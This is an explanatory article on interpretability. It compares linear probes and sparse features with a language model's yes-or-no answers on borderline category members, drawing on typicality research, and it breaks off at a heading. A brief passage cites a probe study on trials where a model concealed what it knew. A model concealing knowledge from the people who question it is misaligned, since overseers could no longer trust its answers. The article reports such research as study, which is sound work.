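# Do Interpretability Probes and a Language Model's Own Answers Draw the Same Category Boundaries?

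## Categories, probes, sparse features and verbal judgments

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers can study how it sorts things into categories in two ways. To find out whether it classes a bandaid as clothing, they can ask it and record the answer, which is its verbal judgment. They can also train a small classifier to tell whether a word names an item of clothing, using only the numbers the model computes while processing that word, and then apply the classifier to "bandaid". Such a classifier is called a probe, and it is a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

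There is little reason to expect the probe and the model's reply to disagree about whether a shirt or a cucumber is clothing. A bandaid is harder to classify because it goes on the body and is often made of fabric, but hardly anyone keeps bandaids in a wardrobe. A competent speaker could reasonably call it clothing or not. If the probe and the reply disagree about the bandaid, it is unclear which of them, if either, gives the model's category. Any answer depends on what a borderline case is, and most of what is known about that comes from psychologists who studied people in the 1970s.

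### Typicality and membership

On the traditional view, a short list of features defines a category. Anything that has all of them is a member, and all members belong equally. Eleanor Rosch doubted that everyday categories work this way. In a 1973 study, she asked people how well each of six items from each of eight categories represented their idea of the category. People gave reliable ratings, and the ratings predicted how long others took to verify sentences such as "a robin is a bird". *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, her 1975 article, extended the method to ten categories of concrete things, including fruit, furniture and clothing, with 50 to 60 items in each. The analysis included 209 students, who rated items on a scale from 1, a very good example, to 7. The instructions gave the example that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, regardless of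 which one a person would rather own.

Such ratings measure typicality, how good an example of its category an item is. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, traced typicality to shared attributes. The most typical members share the most attributes with other members of their category and the fewest with members of other categories. A robin flies, sings and nests in trees, as many birds do, while a penguin does none of these things and swims, as fish do.

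However, Rosch told the students to use 7 both for a member that fits the category very poorly and for something that is not a member at all. The scale therefore ranks items but does not show where the category ends.

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty Princeton undergraduates to answer yes or no to 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and to judge the same pairs again some weeks later. Another 24 students rated typicality on a ten-point scale. The yes-or-no answers gave two measures of doubt for each pair: the share of students who went against the majority and the share who contradicted their own earlier answer. Both were low for clear members of a category, such as chairs as furniture, and for clear nonmembers, such as cucumbers as furniture. For items in the middle of the typicality scale, such as bookends, students disagreed with one another and often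 reversed themselves. *Categories and Concepts*, a Noba psychology textbook chapter, reports that reversals on borderline items reached 22 percent. It also describes a 1979 experiment in which people narrowly judged that sinks were kitchen utensils and that sponges were not.

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degrees between 0 and 1, but their data do not force that conclusion. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller et al., 2025) compares the fuzzy view with a rival view that vague words have precise boundaries nobody knows. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* shows how sharp cutoffs can produce a smooth curve. Suppose each judgment of who is "tall" uses an exact cutoff, but the cutoff varies from one judgment to the next around 180 cm, with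 a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm will then be judged tall half the time, and a man of 185 cm about 84 percent of the time, although no single judgment involved degrees. A gradual slope, whether in people's judgments or in a model, is therefore compatible with either view.

Typicality is different from membership. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but nobody doubts that it is one. Two other psychologists, Osherson and Smith, argued from such cases that the two judgments rest on different mental processes. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replied that the inference is invalid, because two measures can depend on one underlying quantity without having the same range. Let x be an item's similarity to the category's prototype, its idealized best case. Typicality might grow indefinitely with x, as eˣ does. Degree of membership might follow eˣ/(1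 + eˣ), which stays near 0 for low x, rises through a middle region and flattens out just under 1. Robin and penguin are both on the upper flat part, where their degrees of membership are almost equal but their typicality still differs. On this account, a borderline case is an item on the slope, and low typicality suggests, but does not establish, that an item lies there.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, had already tested the idea on 482 items from the 1978 data. Typicality ratings and the share of "yes" votes, which came from separate groups of students, correlated at 0.89. With T for typicality, adjusted for differences between the category lists, the fitted threshold curve was

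z = −2.91 + 0.57 T

where the cumulative normal distribution turns z into a predicted share of "yes" votes. An item with a T of about 5.1 should split the voters evenly. At 7 the prediction is 86 percent and at 3 it is 12 percent. Predicted and observed shares correlated at 0.93 over all the items, and at 0.85 over the 324 items whose "yes" share lay between 5 and 95 percent. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since cutting off both ends of a scale lowers almost any correlation.

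For 36 items, the students' votes differed substantially from what typicality ratings predicted. Students called tomatoes and olives fruit more often than predicted, and called whales, porpoises and seals fish less often. Hampton suggested that people rely more on outward resemblance when rating typicality than when making a yes-or-no decision, for which they also use what they know about a thing's nature. Students also called stoves and refrigerators furniture less often than predicted, possibly because they had the category of appliances in mind. Two ways of questioning people about one category can therefore order the same items differently, and nobody infers from this that people lack the concept.

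### Reading a category from the hidden states

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state, which often contains several thousand numbers. The next layer takes these hidden states as its input. In the models behind most chatbots, a token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the text before it. For example, in the prompt "Is a bandaid clothing?", the model computes the hidden state at "bandaid" without access to the word "clothing", so that state can at most contain general information about bandaids. The hidden state at the question mark can reflect the comparison between the two. A researcher who reports on "the model's representation" has chosen a layer and a token, and a different choice may give a different result.

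A linear probe turns one hidden state, h, into one probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each weight times its number. Adding b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid is the function eˣ/(1 + eˣ), used above for degree of membership. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. To fit the probe, the researcher collects words with known labels, say 200 for garments and 200 for other things, runs them through the model, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the garments and low for the rest. The model does not change. The researcher then tests the probe on words that were not used to fit it.

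The probe's boundary is the set of points where w·h + b equals 0. This is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent of a plane in thousands. Changing w tilts the boundary, while changing b shifts it sideways without changing the order of the items.

The probe is trained on yes-or-no labels, so a p of 0.6 for "bandaid" is an estimated 60 percent chance that a hidden state in that position has the label "clothing". It does not mean that a bandaid is 60 percent clothing. A middling value may mean that the model places bandaids between garments and other things, but it may equally mean that the training words included nothing like a bandaid. The boundary can also depend on who chose the labels, since a probe trained on a tailor's list could draw it in a different place from one trained on a customs officer's.

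Sparse autoencoders do without category labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild hidden states after passing them through a much wider layer in which only a few units may be active at once. In its basic form it has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(E·h + a)

ĥ = D·f + c

The encoder multiplies the hidden state by a matrix E, adds a vector a, and replaces every negative result with zero, which is all that the function ReLU does. The outcome f is a long list of activations, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies f by a second matrix D and adds a vector c to produce ĥ, an approximation of the original h. Training minimizes

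‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes activity. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the few largest activations. Either way, the network represents each hidden state with a handful of units out of many thousands.

Each unit is a sparse feature. After training, a person or another model reads the texts on which a feature is active and labels it. A feature that responds to "shirt", "scarf" and "trousers" and little else might be labeled "clothing", and researchers can then check whether it is active on "bandaid". The label is a guess, because the units were trained to reconstruct vectors and nothing required any of them to match an English noun. If the feature is inactive on an item, that is weak evidence that the model excludes the item from the category, since a more specific feature may be active instead. This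 failure is called feature absorption.

### Putting the question to the model

The simplest verbal judgment is a free-text answer. If a researcher asks whether a bandaid is clothing, the model might answer that it is a medical product, although people do wear it. This reply is informative but hard to score, because someone must decide whether it counts as a yes.

A forced choice removes the need to decide how to score a hedged answer. The researcher permits only certain answer tokens, usually "yes" and "no", and records which one the model ranks highest. The researcher can also ask for a rating from 1 to 7, as Rosch did, but unless the instructions separate poor members from non-members, a rating of 6 for a bandaid could mean either.

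The answer margin keeps the yes-or-no question and recovers a degree. Before a model produces a token it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The margin is

m = logit("yes") − logit("no")

A positive margin m means "yes" wins the forced choice. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, the probability of "yes" is sigmoid(m). A shirt with a margin of 6 and a bandaid with a margin of 0.1 both get a "yes", and only the margin shows that the bandaid was nearly a tie.

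In most current models, the margin is like a probe's score in that both are weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state. Each logit is the dot product of the last layer's hidden state, after rescaling, with a fixed vector for its token. The margin is therefore the dot product of that rescaled hidden state with the difference between the "yes" and "no" vectors. Its weights come from the model's own training and are the same for every yes-or-no question, whereas a researcher fits a clothing probe's weights to clothing alone.

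Probe scores and answer margins come on different scales, so studies often compare them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the category scores above a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three garments get margins of 3, 2 and −1, while a lamp and a cucumber get 0 and −4. The garment scores higher in five of the six possible garment/non-garment pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Subtracting 10 from every margin would make the model answer "no" to every item but leave the AUC at 0.83, because AUC measures only the order of the items, not where the category boundary falls. AUC also requires someone to sort the items into members and non-members beforehand, and competent judges cannot agree on how to sort borderline cases.

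### What a study compares with what

Papers on categories in language models make at least three different comparisons, which can sound similar in summary. Some compare a model's activations with human norms. For example, in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized human ratings collected by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. In these ratings, a bandaid is a less typical piece of clothing than a dress. They then tested whether vectors from more than 40 models group and rank the items as people did. The method requires access to a model's internal vectors, so Shani and colleagues had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, even though anyone can ask those models questions.

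Other studies compare activations with expert labels. Suppose a probe is trained on a zoologist's list to separate fish from other animals, and it then classifies the whale correctly. This shows that the hidden states contain enough information to draw the zoologist's line, but not that the model draws the same line when someone asks it about whales.

The remaining comparison is between a model's activations and the same model's answers about the same items. Only this comparison directly tests whether probes and answers draw the same boundaries, and the other two can't settle the question even together. For example, one study might find that a probe matches the human majority on 85 of 100 borderline items, and another that the same model's answers also match it on 85 of those items. The probe and the answers would agree on all 100 items if they departed from the majority on the same 15, but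 on only 70 if they departed from it on entirely different items.

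## Why a probe and an answer can draw different boundaries

A forced choice is the easiest kind of answer to compare with a probe, because it comes down to a single number. With h now standing for the last layer's rescaled hidden state at the token where the model is about to answer, and u for the "yes" vector minus the "no" vector, the two scores are

answer margin: m = u·h

probe score: s = w·h + b

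Each score puts the item in the category when the score is above 0. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe the answer this way in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* and note that it is correct only if the vector u points along whatever distinguishes members from non-members and zero falls among the margins, not off to one side. A researcher can fit the probe's b to put zero in the right place, but the margin has no such term.

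How often the two scores agree depends on how closely they correlate and on where each cutoff falls among its own scores. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and each cutoff is at the average of its scores, the rate of agreement is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67 percent agreement, and 0.9 gives 86 percent. Even at 0.99, the scores disagree on about one item in 22. If the correlation is perfect but the cutoffs differ, the scores disagree on exactly the items between the cutoffs. Real scores for a category probably form two clumps instead of one bell curve, so these percentages are only a guide.

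The direction of the disagreements can suggest their source. If only the cutoffs differ, every disagreement is in the same direction, for example when the model answers "yes" and the probe classifies the item as "no". Disagreements occur in both directions when the scores order the items differently.

### Different directions

Two weight vectors can point in very different directions and still order items almost identically. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, which vary independently across items with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Let w be (1, 5) and u be (1, −5). Their cosine is −0.92, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. But the second number varies so little that the two vectors' scores both follow the first number closely, and they correlate at 0.995.

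A cosine that takes this into account is

cos_Σ(w, u) = wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw · uᵀΣu)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. The result is simply the correlation ρ between the two scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used it to compare probes that they had trained to recognize true statements of different kinds. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one kind would work on another, with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Their hidden states contained 8,192 numbers but had an effective dimensionality below 100. A report that a probe's direction is nearly at right angles to u is therefore weak evidence that the two sort items differently.

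A probe and an answer may draw different boundaries because the probe can cancel out interference that the answer does not. Suppose one number in the hidden state equals c + f, where c is 1 for clothing and 0 for everything else, and f reflects how common the word is. Another number equals f alone. If clothing words are no more common than other words, the two groups differ on average only in the first number. The best weights for the probe are still 1 and −1, because subtracting the second number from the first removes f and leaves c. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) works through a similar example and concludes that the interference largely determines the direction of the weights. If the model's answer depended only on the first number, f would still affect it, and the model would answer "yes" more readily for common words than for rare ones. The probe would then identify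 clothing more reliably than the answer does, but it would do so with a subtraction that the model does not perform when it answers.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives a general rule for detecting a concept. If hidden states move along a direction v when the concept changes, the best detector has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. The detector points along v only when the hidden states vary equally in all directions. Similarly, in a sparse autoencoder, the encoder's weights detect a feature, and the decoder's weights give the direction in which it is written back.

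Chance can also pull a probe's weights away from u. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a quantity by linear regression. Along each principal direction of the hidden states, which are directions chosen so that their values do not correlate, the fitted weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction with a chance covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. A direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 10 gets a weight of only 0.1. Setting λ/n to 0.01 brings the first weight down to 0.1 and leaves the second almost unchanged. In the language model Llama-2-7B, the unpenalized probe predicted people's birth years with the smallest error on the data used to fit it, yet changing hidden states along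 its direction hardly moved the model's answers. Most category probes are classifiers, for which this exact formula does not hold, but they too can pick up chance patterns in directions that barely vary. That is a good reason to penalize their weights.

### Different thresholds

A probe and a model's answers can draw different boundaries even when they rank the items in the same order. In the following invented example, a researcher has a probe score and an answer margin for whether each of ten animals is a fish.

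| Animal | Probe score | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Trout | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Tuna | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Shark | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Eel | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Seahorse | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Dolphin | −0.6 | 2.3 |
| Whale | −1.1 | 1.6 |
| Jellyfish | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| Sparrow | −5.2 | −2.9 |

The probe classifies six of the ten animals as fish, and the model answers "yes" to nine. They agree on seven, or 70 percent, which is not much better than the 58 percent expected from two unrelated judges who said "yes" at those rates. But the two scores rank the animals identically. The three disagreements are all animals that the model calls fish and the probe does not, and they rank between the six that both count as fish and the one that both reject. Subtracting 3 from every margin or adding 2 to every probe score would produce complete agreement, and the scores provide no basis for choosing between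 these corrections. AUC ignores cutoffs, so it cannot detect this difference between the probe and the model.

A zoologist would agree with the probe here, but the probe's cutoff depends partly on the researcher's choices. Suppose a clothing probe is trained on 200 garments and 200 other things, and the researcher then adds 600 more non-garments of the same kind and retrains it. In a well-fitted logistic probe, b falls by about ln 4, or 1.39, and an item that had a probability of 0.5 now has 0.2. This change reflects only the smaller share of clothing in the training set. Researchers can also set the cutoff directly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to look for errors, calibrates the decision threshold separately after training, and lowering it makes the probe flag more items.

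The corresponding quantity for the model is the threshold offset, which Villuri and colleagues measure as the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. For the ten animals it is 3.5/3.0, or about 1.2. If margins followed a normal distribution, the model would answer "yes" to 84 percent of items at an offset of 1 and to 98 percent at an offset of 2. An offset near zero is desirable only if about half the items are members, so a list made up mostly of fish should have a positive offset.

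### Between the hidden state and the answer

The comparison so far has assumed that the probe uses the same hidden state as the answer. In practice, researchers often probe a middle layer, where their probe works best, while the model answers from the last layer. The layers in between transform the hidden state, so the vector u is not directly comparable with a middle layer's w. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found that a probe on middle layers answered questions about cause and effect correctly more than 90 percent of the time, but the model's output step, applied directly to middle-layer hidden states, picked the right answer only 50 to 58 percent of the time.

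It is tempting to conclude, when a probe beats the answer, that the later layers lost the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why this does not follow. Let Z be the correct label and H the uncertainty about Z that remains once something else is known. For a forced choice between "yes" and "no", their argument gives

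H(Z | h) ≤ H(Z | logits) ≤ H(Z | answer)

Each quantity is computed from the one before, so uncertainty about the label can only stay the same or grow. But either step could explain why a probe beats the answer. Suppose the logit for "no" is always 0, and the logit for "yes" is −1 for members and −2 for non-members. The logits separate the groups perfectly, but the model answers "no" every time, so it is wrong about every member. A probe on h could be right about all of them.

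Researchers can test whether information disappeared before the logits by training one classifier on the hidden state and another on the logits, then comparing them on new items. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, a small model that had to recall which task a prompt had assigned to which name. On the 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, they detected no advantage for the hidden-state classifier over the logit classifier. They had only about 20 training examples per class, so they could have missed a modest advantage.

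The inequality assumes an ideal decoder, which a linear probe is not. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. Mathematically, the message contains the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Computation can therefore create usable information, so a linear probe may do better at a late layer than at an early one. It may also do worse at a late layer because the model has stored the category in a form that a flat boundary can't separate. When a probe's accuracy drops between layers, the category has become harder to read linearly, but it isn't necessarily gone.

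The formula for m also does not account for the possibility that the model never produces a usable answer. It may begin with "Sure", refuse, or write a paragraph without committing to an answer. The margin is defined in all these cases, but it may not match what a user would read. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token score to the option that models chose in their written replies. On opinion questions, the two differed in 66 percent of cases for the smallest version of Llama 2's chat model and in 13 percent for the largest. Refusals explained much of the mismatch but not all of it. Villuri and colleagues found that 113 of 1,200 replies from a more recent model contained neither "yes" nor "no". If a model reasons in writing first, it answers from a hidden state that reflects its reasoning as well as the question, so its answer and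 a probe applied at the end of the question draw on different computations.

### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

Villuri and colleagues sort these possibilities into three regimes for a model whose answers carry no information about the correct label, for example because it answers "yes" to everything. In miscalibration, the margin ranks members above non-members, but an offset pushes all the margins to one side of zero. In misalignment, which they also call concealment, a probe can separate members from non-members but the margin cannot, because the information is in the hidden states but u does not capture it. In absence, neither the margin nor a probe at any layer does much better than guessing.

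| Regime | AUC of answers | AUC of margin | AUC of probe | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | About 0.5 | High | Not needed | Moving the cutoff |
| Misalignment | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
| Absence | About 0.5 | Low | Low | Nothing |

The margin is needed to tell miscalibration from misalignment, because a probe's AUC and the accuracy of the answers aren't enough to distinguish them. Miscalibration can be corrected with one number, which anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can estimate, whereas correcting misalignment requires looking inside the model. The regimes can also mix. The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested had a large offset and a slight misalignment. Another case fits none of the three regimes. When they replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, one model's margin had an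 AUC of 0.03, which means that it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Reversing the margin's sign would correct this, but no change of cutoff would.

"Absence" means only that a linear probe found nothing, and a more flexible classifier or a better choice of token might still find something.

These definitions do not carry over directly to borderline cases because they require correct labels. Villuri and colleagues had such labels because their items were logical arguments, but bandaids and bookends have none. The two scores can still be compared with each other on the borderline items alone. If they rank those items similarly but the model answers "yes" much more often than the probe does, the difference resembles miscalibration. If each score ranks the items consistently across repeated measurements but the two rankings differ, the difference resembles misalignment. If neither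 ranking is consistent, there may be no boundary there to compare.

Borderline items also need separate treatment because a high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about them. In a second invented example, a study compares a probe with a model's answers on 1,000 items, of which 50 are borderline. The two agree on all 950 clear items but on only 25 of the borderline ones, no more than expected by chance. Overall agreement is still 97.5 percent. If they disagreed on every borderline item, it would be 95 percent.

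Clear items can inflate a correlation in the same way, as in Hampton's data. Reporting the 50 separately helps, but if the true rate of agreement were 50 percent, samples that small would commonly produce anything from 36 to 64 percent. If the researcher picks items because their answer margins are close to zero, those items will show poor agreement almost automatically, since a tiny change in the margin reverses the answer. Disagreement among people is a better criterion for picking items, because it does not depend on either of the scores being compared.

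### Whose boundary the probe learns

A probe also needs someone to supply labels for its training examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this labeling function as a basic requirement of the method. If a probe and an answer classify a whale differently, it may be because the probe learned from a zoologist's labels while the model answered as an ordinary speaker would.

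A probe trained on expert labels can show only that the model's activations contain the information needed to draw the experts' boundary. Expert labels are most useful when the question has a factual answer, such as whether whales are fish. They are less useful for deciding whether a bookend is furniture, because no science defines furniture.

Labels from human votes can preserve the doubt that expert labels remove. If 55 people in 100 call a bandaid clothing, the researcher can train the probe toward 0.55 instead of rounding up to "yes". A score of 0.6 for a new item is then an estimate that 60 percent of similar people would call it clothing. If the probe succeeds, it shows that the model's hidden states contain information about how people's judgments divide. The model's answers might still put the cutoff where few people would.

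A researcher can also train the probe on the model's own answers. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The probes for the model's choice were often more than 90 percent accurate. The weights of the two probes were on average 60 to 80 degrees apart in the middle layers and nearly 90 degrees apart in later layers, about the angle expected between random directions. But a second measure, which compared the probes using the actual hidden states, showed much more overlap than chance would produce, so the angles alone, like the ordinary cosine, probably exaggerate the difference.

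A probe trained on the model's answers cannot uncover a second boundary, because it is trained to reproduce the boundary that the answers already draw. It can show how much disagreement comes from the probing method itself. Suppose that such a probe matches the model's answers on only 88 percent of new borderline items. Linear probing then gets about 12 percent of them wrong even when trained on the answers, so a 12 percent disagreement between the answers and a probe trained on expert labels is not evidence of a hidden second boundary.

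A probe may also be tracking the model's answer without researchers noticing. If a study looks only at yes-or-no questions that the model gets wrong, the correct answer is always the opposite of the model's, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting the answer the model is about to give and reversing it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a probe on a two-option task scored 0.985, but fell to chance when it was trained on trials with honest answers and tested on trials where the model concealed what it knew.

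The remaining choice is to train only on clear cases, such as shirts and cucumbers, and then apply the probe to bandaids. This is the fairest choice for the present question because the expert, the crowd and the model all label clear cases the same way, so training on them doesn't teach the probe any one party's view of the borderline. Ding and Zhang used a similar design for causal questions. They fitted their probe only where the evidence in the prompt agreed with common sense, froze it, and then tested it where the two conflicted. On the conflicting items, the probe's output nearly always matched the evidence, although its training had not distinguished evidence from common sense.

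Training a probe only on clear cases leaves its boundary poorly determined. A probe trained on 400 words, each represented by a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, has more weights than examples. Infinitely many flat boundaries will separate the garments from the rest without error, and they can place the bandaid on different sides. The boundary the probe learns depends on the penalty on the weights and on which garments were in the list. Such a probe can show that the clear cases differ in a way that extends to new clear cases, but its classification of a borderline item should be trusted only if it stays the same when the training list changes.

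### Control tasks, and whether the model uses what a probe finds

With so many weights, a probe can fit meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by memorizing which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

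A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have achieved most of its score by memorizing words. This is a strong reason to keep category probes linear.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, and the ideal solution is pure memorization. The objection is weaker for categories of things, since a shirt is clothing in every sentence. A more important limitation is that memorized tags help only with words that appear in both the training set and the test set, as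 Hewitt and Liang note. If a researcher tests a clothing probe entirely on nouns that were not in its training set, any probe's accuracy on random tags will be at chance, and the control adds no information. The control is needed when the same nouns appear in both sets in different sentences.

For unfamiliar nouns, the greater danger is that the probe has learned a different category from the one intended. A probe that separates garments from vegetables, for example, may have learned to detect manufactured things. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control that can be adapted to this problem. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control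 therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so the control probe can still use position. The real probes did better in all 50 comparisons, with an average AUC advantage of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. For clothing, the equivalent control would shuffle labels among manufactured things and leave the vegetables' labels unchanged. Any advantage the real probe kept would have to come from something more specific than manufacture.

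Even a probe that passes every control may detect information that the model does not use in its answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that this can happen because researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's success depends only on a correlation between hidden states and labels. For example, a model must predict words such as "calf" and "blowhole" in texts about whales, and a probe could use information that helps with those predictions to separate whales from fish. The model's answer to "Is a whale a fish?" might depend on other information in the same hidden state.

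Experiments that alter hidden states have confirmed that the information a probe can recover from a model may differ from the information the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could recover three properties of a bracket sequence from small models, but only one of those properties affected the models' performance. Conversely, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), replacing certain middle-layer states changed how many objects a vision model counted, even though probes could recover little about the count from those states. Therefore, even if a probe detects nothing about clothing in the hidden state at "bandaid", that state may still help determine the answer.

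## How far each boundary moves when the test is reworded or relabeled

Before comparing a probe's boundary with the boundary in a model's answers, a researcher needs to know how much rewording or relabeling the test moves each one. If rewording a question changes the model's answer about bandaids, a probe may disagree with the answer to one wording and agree with the answer to another.

McCloskey and Glucksberg measured this kind of instability in people by asking the same question twice, some weeks apart. Repeating a question reveals little about a language model. A model that always picks its highest-scoring token will give the same answer to an identical prompt, even if another token scored almost as high. If it instead samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, its answers will vary, but only as those probabilities already predict. To learn anything new, researchers have to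 change the wording, the order of the options, the surrounding text or the task. For a probe, they can also change the training labels.

### Rewording the question

Suppose a new wording lowers every answer margin by 2. Of the ten animals in the earlier fish example, only the whale (1.6) and the jellyfish (0.7) would change from "yes" to "no", and the ranking would stay the same. Now suppose the new wording instead moves each margin by its own random amount, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability that an item with margin m changes sides is then

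P(change) = Φ(−|m|)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 24 percent for the jellyfish, 5 percent for the whale and practically zero for the salmon. Either way, the changes are concentrated near the boundary.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) asked 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters to classify statements as true, false or neither, using three versions of the same instructions. One of the three datasets, Word Definitions, contains dictionary claims, many about category membership, such as "Shouter is a type of a communicator". The other two pair cities with countries and drugs with the conditions they treat. The "neither" statements use invented names, so no fact makes them true or false. The models chose among numbered options, and the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each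 number. One variant replaced "correct" and "incorrect" with "true" and "false", and another shuffled the numbers.

These small changes sometimes altered a model's score considerably, especially in the Qwen family. Shuffling the numbers tended to lower the scores of models trained for chat. The wording generally mattered less on Word Definitions, but scores there were also much lower, so they had less room to fall.

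A model can make the same number of errors under each wording but on different items, so its score can be stable while its answers change. To find out whether its verdicts on borderline items stay the same, a researcher has to count the changes item by item.

### Changing the task

The category a model appears to use can also depend on the task. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses. They then tested eight models, two of which also process images, on the people's lists. They put up to ten kinds into a sentence stating that these "are types of" some category, and repeated the sentence with every possible category name. They counted the sentence with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity measures how unpredictable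 a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th of the N tokens, given the tokens before it.

The models chose correctly for 84 to 98 percent of the lists when the options were the 187 specific categories, such as fir or plane, but for only 38 to 64 percent when the options were 12 broad categories, such as plant or vehicle. Accuracy was lower with the broad categories even though guessing would succeed far more often with 12 options than with 187. Nemo-12B, for example, scored 95 percent on the specific categories and 46 percent on the broad ones.

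The models could produce these figures even if they had learned that a fir is a plant. Pedrotti and colleagues note that the Italian name of a kind often contains the name of its specific category. *Abete di Natale*, a Christmas tree, contains *abete*, the word for fir, so a model could choose correctly by favoring a word it has just processed. They also suggest that these kinds appeared in the training data more often with the specific word than with the broad one. Some category names are more predictable than others in any sentence, and perplexity includes that difference, so it can favor one category on every item, much as a threshold offset favors "yes".

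The results differed again when the models had to produce examples. When asked to list kinds of fir, Idefics2-8B, one of the image-processing models, included acacia, eucalyptus and maple. In the sentence test, it matched 94 percent of the lists to the right specific category. These results are compatible because the model was never asked in the sentence test whether a maple is a fir. But a researcher who used only the model's list would draw a much wider boundary around firs than one who used only the sentence test.

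Pedrotti and colleagues also tested whether the models preferred the kind that people thought of most readily over the one they thought of least readily. The models' rankings resembled people's mainly where people had a clear favorite. Where people's preference was strong, seven of the eight models chose people's preferred kind more than half the time, and the best did so 70 percent of the time. For the 57 categories where people's preference was slight, seven of the eight chose it less than half the time, though with so few pairs none of those scores is clearly different from guessing.

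In the sentence tests, the models never gave a verbal judgment. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared asking models about language with measuring the probabilities they gave to words. The measured probabilities were generally the better guide to what the models had learned, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. The models tested are now old, but the distinction still applies, so a low perplexity for "firs are types of plants" does not guarantee a "yes" to "Is a fir a plant?"

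### A probe with a third category

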